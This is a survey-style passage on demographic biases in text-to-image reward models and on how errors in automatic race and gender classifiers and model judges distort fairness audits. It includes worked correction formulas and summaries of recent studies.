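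Whether real or generated pictures make the better test depends on how developers use the score. The LAION predictor filters web photographs, so results on real faces matter more for it. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS mostly rate generated images, so results on those images matter more for them. If HPSv2 gives higher scores to darker-skinned people in generated images because of how SDXL draws them, a program that uses HPSv2 to select such images will still choose darker-skinned people more often.

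Xu calls the study complementary to that of Abdel Magid and colleagues, "not corrective". People judge race by hair and facial features as well as skin, so a Black man still looks Black when a photograph is edited to lighten his skin. The experiment therefore cannot show whether HPS prefers White people to Black people. Abdel Magid and colleagues had decided against measuring race by skin tone, partly because skin tone depended too much on lighting in generated images. Xu's results on synthetic faces support that decision.

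Xu also compared the seven racial groups in FairFace. After correction for multiple tests, only HPSv2 showed a significant difference between groups. It gave slightly higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces. With about 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed moderate differences in the other three models.

### Attractive faces

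Reward models may also respond to how attractive a person looks. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested whether people respond this way. They told 47 participants that all the faces in a survey were AI-generated, although half were real photographs of celebrities. The participants ranked 20 sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and then rated how attractive each face was.

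Comparing only the two real photographs in each set keeps image quality roughly constant. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.028). Because the participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

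Public leaderboards rank image generators by such choices, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Mannering and colleagues simulated a contest between two teams, using the participants' rankings to decide each match. One team consisted of the less attractive real face from each set and the other of the more attractive generated face. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches:

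1 / (1 + 10^(−124/400)) = 0.67

When they paired the more attractive real faces with the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by about 12 points. The results are not symmetrical because the teams' average attractiveness differed by 34 points out of 100 in the first contest and by 10 in the second. They constructed both contests to show what could happen, and a real leaderboard also includes many prompts without faces. The simulation therefore does not measure how much attractiveness distorts current rankings.

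To test reward models, the researchers edited 100 celebrity photographs, changing one of 40 labelled attributes at a time, such as "attractive", "young" or "pale skin". They then measured how strongly each edit correlated with the score:

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
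| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

For MPS, another model trained on people's choices, "pointy nose" had the same correlation to two decimal places. "Attractive" was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION predictor, neither of which was trained on choices between generated images.

An edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also make it look younger and more made-up, and "young" (0.56) and "wearing lipstick" (0.51) were among the top five attributes for PickScore. The editing can also affect image quality. The researchers therefore checked HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models trained partly on real photographs, on two collections of unedited faces. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation.

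The preference can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the results with HPSv2.1, using the same method as Abdel Magid and colleagues. For one generator, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, and almost all the faces whose age group changed became younger. All 300 faces were labelled White at the start, so this test could not show a change of race. When the researchers used PickScore to retrain a small face generator, the faces also became younger and more feminine, and faces that were not White often became White.

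Abdel Magid and colleagues found many changes in the opposite direction, from female to male, when they optimised pictures of people at work with ImageReward and CLIP. The direction of the gender shift evidently depends on the reward model and the prompt, so a developer cannot assume that a shift found in portraits will also appear in pictures of pilots.

### Where the preferences come from

A reward model could get a preference from its raters, its base model, or the images the raters had to choose between. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tracked gender and ethnicity through the raters' recorded choices, the reward models, and videos from a generator retrained with those models.

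The first comparison used pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same thing, such as cooking or reading. Raters preferred men for 18 of 26 activities in the HPSv2 data and women for 11 of 18 in the PickScore data. The PickScore result is weak evidence of a preference for women. If men and women were equally likely to be preferred for each activity, women would be preferred for at least 11 of 18 activities about 24% of the time, and men for at least 18 of 26 about 4% of the time.

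To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, and scored them with prompts that did not mention gender. They then retrained a video generator with each reward model. Before this, men made up about 90% of the people in its videos:

| | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the training data | men, 18 of 26 activities | data not released | women, 11 of 18 activities |
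| Average score of men minus women (standard deviations) | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Men in the videos after retraining | 96% | 61% | 69% |

CLIP, the base model for all three, had a difference of −0.07. HPSv2.0's strong preference for men therefore came from training on people's choices, while PickScore's slight preference for women was mostly already present in CLIP. The two versions of HPS lean in opposite directions, so an audit of "HPS" should state which version it tested.

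The reward models' preferences do not fully explain the changes in the videos. PickScore preferred women slightly more than HPSv2.1 did but changed the videos less. Cai and colleagues did not retrain the generator with a reward that treats men and women equally, so some of the drop from 90% may have other causes.

The evidence on race is less consistent. White people appeared in 43% of the preferred images in the HPSv2 data and 40% in the PickScore data. Cai and colleagues treat this as a preference for White people, but it could also reflect how many of the available images showed White people. The reward models did not clearly favour White people. HPSv2.0 scored them below average and Middle Eastern people highest, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people first. One study used pictures of everyday activities and the other used mostly portraits and pictures of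 occupations, so a preference for White people in one kind of picture may not extend to the other.

White people dominated the videos before any retraining, so most of the imbalance came from the video generator itself. Cai and colleagues report that retraining with HPSv2.1 improved the balance, but they appear to have measured each group against an equal share among only the groups that appeared. When fewer groups appear, the equal share rises and White people seem less overrepresented. Converting their figures back into shares gives about 89% White people before retraining, 87% after retraining with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore.

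The bias towards attractive faces most likely comes from the raters. They favoured attractive faces even among real photographs, and the two models that had not learned from such choices did not show the bias.

It is harder to determine how much the generated images contribute. If a generator draws White faces with fewer distortions than Black faces, raters who care only about quality will choose more White faces, and the reward model may learn to use race as a sign of quality. None of these studies tested this, which would require choices between equally well-drawn images of different groups.

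### Repairs

One possible fix is to change what raters are asked. The survey by Mannering and colleagues suggests that asking about fidelity reduces the advantage of attractive faces but doesn't remove it. ImageReward, whose instructions put the least weight on personal taste, also had the weakest link with attractiveness. But better instructions may not help with race, because optimising with ImageReward still changed 76.1% of the people labelled Asian, Black or Latino to White.

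A developer can also correct a finished reward model. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score S according to the predicted attractiveness A of the face:

corrected score = S + β₀ × A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − corrected score‖² + λ × I(A; corrected score)

The first term keeps the scores close to their original values. In the second, I is the mutual information between attractiveness and the score, which is zero when the two are independent. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000. The correlation between score and attractiveness fell for all 20 combinations of reward model and generator. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

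The correction depends on another model's predictions of who is attractive, which matched the human labels for 81% of celebrity photographs. Mannering and colleagues tested the correction only on finished images. An optimiser might still find faces that people consider attractive but the model does not label as attractive, and so avoid the correction.

Cai and colleagues offset a video generator's bias toward men with a reward model biased toward women. They trained the reward model on ordinary pairs from the HPSv2 data and 2.94 million image pairs in which the one showing a woman was always labeled as better. Retraining the generator with this reward model lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%. They chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would leave the generator's existing bias in place. However, the right amount of counter-bias depends on the generator, and a reward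 that always favors women could worsen the imbalance in activities where the generator already shows mostly women.

*HoloFair* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on the demographic mix of the generated images. For each prompt, the generator makes a set of images, and a classifier counts the people in each demographic category. Images of people from categories that are rare in the set earn a higher reward, and this bonus shrinks as the set becomes more balanced. The default target is an equal share for every category, but a developer can choose another. This avoids a fixed preference for one gender or race, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier labels many Latino people as White, for example, it will undercount Latino people, and the reward will push the generator to depict too many of them.

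## Audits that use a model to recognise race and gender

Researchers who audit image generators have to count people by race and gender in thousands of pictures, and they usually use a model to do this. Any mistakes in the model's labels become part of the measured bias.

### How audits label people

According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, researchers use pretrained classifiers, compare embeddings, or ask a generative model about each picture. A common classifier is FairFace, a network trained on a dataset of face photographs with the same name. Other audits use CLIP. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) used it to compare generated pictures with the phrases "A male person" and "A female person", and concluded that CLIP could replace human annotators in finding pictures that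 show the wrong gender.

For their audit of reward models, Abdel Magid and colleagues used the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who had stated their own race (Asian, Black, Latino or White) and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of each of the eight groups:

anchor(g) = mean of E(x) over all portraits x of group g, rescaled to length 1

Each generated picture then got the label of the anchor with the highest cosine similarity to it. The categories are therefore based on how real people describe themselves. But a generated person has no identity to report, so the label only shows which group's portraits the picture most resembles.

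### How classifier errors change a measured share

Suppose a classifier finds 70% of a group's members and wrongly adds 5% of everyone else:

| True share | Correctly found | Wrongly added | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| 50% | 35% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The classifier understates the share of a common group and measures a very rare one at three times its true share. It would measure a share of 5% even for a generator that never showed the group.

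If both rates are known, a researcher can recover the true share:

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of the group that the classifier correctly identifies, and f is the share of other people that it wrongly counts as members. With s = 0.70, f = 0.05 and a measured share of 37.5%, the corrected share is (0.375 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 50%.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) derives this correction and tests it on generated faces labelled by hand. In one set, 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% measured 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. The paper notes that the original error, 4.98% of the true share, is larger than the fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35% reported in some earlier papers. Those improvements could still be real, because a classifier with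 the same error rates on both generators would shrink the difference between their shares but not reverse it.

The wording of the prompt can affect an audit's result much more than the classifier's errors do. In the same study, the true share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures was 22.6% for "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% for "A photo with the face of a person". CLIP's measurements were off by less than two percentage points for every prompt.

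Dividing by s − f also magnifies chance variation in the sample. Suppose a classifier labels 50% of Latino faces and 40% of Indian faces as Latino. In a set containing only these two groups, the correction divides by 0.10, so a sampling error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten. Groups that a classifier often confuses are therefore hard to count separately, even if researchers know exactly how often it confuses them.

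### Error rates on real and generated images

Researchers usually measure s and f on real photographs, because those come with labels. The correction is wrong if these rates differ on generated images. Suppose the classifier in the table finds 90% of the group in generated images, compared with 70% in real photographs, perhaps because the generator draws more typical faces. A true share of 50% would then be measured as 47.5%. Correcting this with the rates from real photographs gives (0.475 − 0.05)/0.65 = 65%, so the correction increases the error from 2.5 points to 15. If the false-positive rate is lower on generated images, the corrected share can be negative.

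Teo and colleagues checked for this problem and found that, across four classifiers and two face generators, the rates on real and generated faces were within two points of each other. But this was a favourable case, because the generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits that supplied the real faces, and the test covered only gender and black hair.

There is indirect evidence that generated faces can be harder for a model than real ones. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) tested face verification, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. Verification worked less well on generated faces than on real ones in almost every comparison, except for one set of generated White faces. Recognising race is a different task, so the size of the difference may not be the same.

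Two recent studies tested how accurately classifiers label race in generated images, treating the race named in the prompt as the correct answer. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace and CLIP matched the prompt for 95% to 96% of the faces, and DeepFace for 88%. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, ran a similar test on eight generators and found that FairFace reliably distinguished Asian from White faces. However, a generator asked for "a Black woman" may draw someone who fits the category more clearly than the people it draws for "a doctor", so accuracy in these tests is probably higher than in a real audit, where the prompts leave race out.

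*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) controls the style of the images through the prompt, which makes race and skin tone easier to classify. The results may then apply only to images in that style.

### Reclassification rates in the reward-model audit

In the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, 89.2% of the pictures initially labelled Asian, Black or Latino were labelled White after optimisation with HPS, and 36.2% after optimisation with CLIP. They give no accuracy rate in their description of the labelling method.

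If the anchors wrongly assigned 10% of Asian, Black and Latino people to the White group, with independent errors on each picture, about 10% of the pictures would seem to turn White even if optimisation changed nobody's appearance. Random errors of this size cannot explain a rate of 89.2%. If only half of the people had really become White, and the method recognised 95% of them, it would have to mislabel 83% of the others as White to produce 89.2%. The 36.2% for CLIP is weaker evidence of real change, because an error rate of 36% could produce it alone.

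Optimisation might also change the error rate. If it made pictures brighter, for example, their embeddings could move closer to a White anchor even though people would still see a Black woman. When the researchers reversed the objective for HPS and ImageReward, more pictures moved into the Black category. This is consistent with a real effect of the reward, but darker pictures could produce the same result if the anchors respond to brightness. The labelling method also uses CLIP, the model from which HPS was trained, so the two may share some errors. Having people label a few hundred pictures from before and after optimisation would show how much of the change is visible to them.

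Wei and colleagues compared 56,000 faces generated with prompts for different emotions. Prompts for sadness and fear produced more faces that FairFace labelled White, middle-aged and male. To check whether FairFace's errors could explain this, the researchers tested it separately for each emotion. It recognised the requested gender at least 97% of the time and confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. Differences in error rates between emotions are too small to explain a large shift towards men.

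### Pictures in which gender is unclear

A classifier may also label pictures that show no recognisable person. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had two annotators label 6,000 pictures from three generators. In 12.48% of them, the annotators could not determine anyone's gender, for example because the picture showed several people, nobody or only someone's back. Lyu and colleagues then calculated a bias score:

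bias score = average over prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

A score of 0 means equal numbers for every prompt, and 1 means that each prompt produced only men or only women. The table shows how some of the tools performed. The last column gives the relative error in the bias score for the generator Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0:

| Tool | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures removed | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Error in bias score |
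|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −4.9% |
| CLIP, only when at least 90% confident | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +4.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | −0.5% |

The confident version of CLIP was the most accurate at classifying the pictures it kept, but it overstated the bias most. It kept only three or four of the 20 pictures per prompt, and small samples are often lopsided by chance. A generator that is equally likely to draw a man or a woman has an expected bias score of 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.38 with four. High accuracy on the pictures a model keeps is therefore a poor guide to whether an audit measures bias correctly.

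All the tools were less accurate for women than for men. Women made up 27.6% of the people whose gender the annotators could determine, and FairFace's error rates would reduce the measured share to about 25%.

Lyu and colleagues' own method, CLIP-Enhance, removes pictures without a clear face or with several prominent people before CLIP labels the rest. They designed it after studying the errors on these 6,000 pictures and tested it on the same ones, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

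### Model judges that grade bias in words

Some researchers use a model to judge whether a written answer about a picture relies on a stereotype, which counting people cannot show. Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025), in *Bias in the Picture*, collected 1,343 questions about news photographs and put them to 15 vision-language models. They had GPT-4o grade each answer for relevance, faithfulness to the picture and bias, and told it to penalise stereotypes that nothing visible supported.

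The bias scale runs from 0 to 100. Its bands are no bias (0–9), slight (10–29), moderate (30–59), significant (60–79) and extreme (80–100). But the same rubric also defines the score as

bias score = biased opinions / all subjective opinions × 100

These definitions conflict. Under the formula, an answer whose only opinion is mildly stereotyped scores 100, though it belongs in the slight band, and an answer with one overtly bigoted opinion among ten scores 10, though it belongs in the extreme band. An answer with no subjective opinions has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

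The models' average scores ranged from 9.5 for Qwen2.5-VL to 19.6 for PaliGemma. An average of 15 could mean that most answers were slightly biased or that a few were extremely biased. Averaging the published results over the 15 models gives 21 for questions about occupation, 17.5 for gender and 9 for race. The models may have given less biased answers about race, or GPT-4o may have missed more of the racial stereotypes. Narayanan and colleagues had people check some of GPT-4o's judgments, but acknowledge that it may overestimate or underestimate subtle harms.

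A judge can decide whether a stereotype has visible support only if it looks at the picture. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that judges often make little use of it. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, GPT-4o agreed with people in 66.5% of cases with the picture and 65.5% without it. Zou and colleagues trace this to informativeness bias:

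informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one

For GPT-4o, the difference was 59 points, and it was still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers equally long. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the picture did not show. The judge preferred an answer with an invented name to one that correctly said the name was not visible, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly. The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge first correct the answers against the picture, then compare the originals with the corrected version.

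In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues tested judges that grade one answer at a time, as GPT-4o did in *Bias in the Picture*. Besides replacing pictures, they removed both the picture and the question, so the judge had nothing to check the answer against. GPT-5.1's grades fell by only 20% of the largest possible drop, compared with 99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Both studies concern judging in general and do not compare demographic groups, but their findings could matter for bias. A judge that rewards detail may score the more informative "a nurse comforting a patient" above "a woman in scrubs beside a bed", even if the woman is a surgeon.

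Abdel Magid and colleagues found a link between White people and positive descriptions in VQAScore. This is the closest evidence on groups, but VQAScore gives a probability rather than a grade with reasons. None of the studies described here tested a judge directly by pairing one written answer with matched pictures of people of different races or genders and checking whether the grade changed.

### The case for automatic labels, and how to check them

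Automatic labels make much larger audits possible. Lyu and colleagues limited their list of prompts because labelling the pictures by hand took so much work, while Wei and colleagues could examine more than nine times as many. A fixed classifier also applies the same rule to every picture, and other researchers can easily repeat the measurement. Human labels are not perfectly reliable either, although the two annotators in the study of gender detectors agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

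The best check on the model is to have people label a sample of the audited pictures, because this gives the model's error rates on those pictures. The sample needs enough members of each group. Estimating a 70% detection rate to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 320 pictures of the group. If the group makes up 2% of the output, annotators would have to look through about 16,000 pictures to find that many. Generating pictures from prompts that name the group avoids this work, but those pictures may be easier to classify than the ones in the audit.

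Using several classifiers helps most when they have different weaknesses. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed closely on both race and gender (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for each). High agreement is reassuring, but it cannot reveal mistakes that all three make. *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (2025) applies the same idea to model judges by combining grades from three judges of different model families. The combined grades could still favour informative answers if all three judges do.

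Self-reported labels are the best standard for testing a classifier on real photographs. On the Chicago Face Database, the FairFace classifier was right about gender for 97% of people and about race for 90%. People in generated images have no self-reported labels, so researchers can only check whether the classifier's labels match what viewers perceive.

### People the categories leave out

FairFace was much less accurate for Latino and Indian people than for others, so Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category, "Others". In a test, 19 people also often confused these three groups with each other, although they recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time. Merging the groups makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect whether a generator leaves out one of the three.

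Other audits use different racial categories. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) evaluates its results with a classifier that puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in a single category. A generator could replace every Latino person with a White person without changing its score. The Chicago anchors have a Latino category but none for Middle Eastern, Indian or Indigenous people, so the method assigns people from these groups to one of its four races.

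Almost all of these tools recognise only two genders. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) relays the criticism that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people and that appearance alone should not determine gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) left nonbinary people out of its analysis because guessing from appearance who is nonbinary could misrepresent them. That is a good reason not to add a "nonbinary" label to a classifier, but an audit with only two labels can report a perfect balance of men and women and still show nothing about how a generator depicts nonbinary people. Researchers could instead ask nonbinary people to judge pictures generated from prompts that mention them, as the community raters judged pictures of disabled people.
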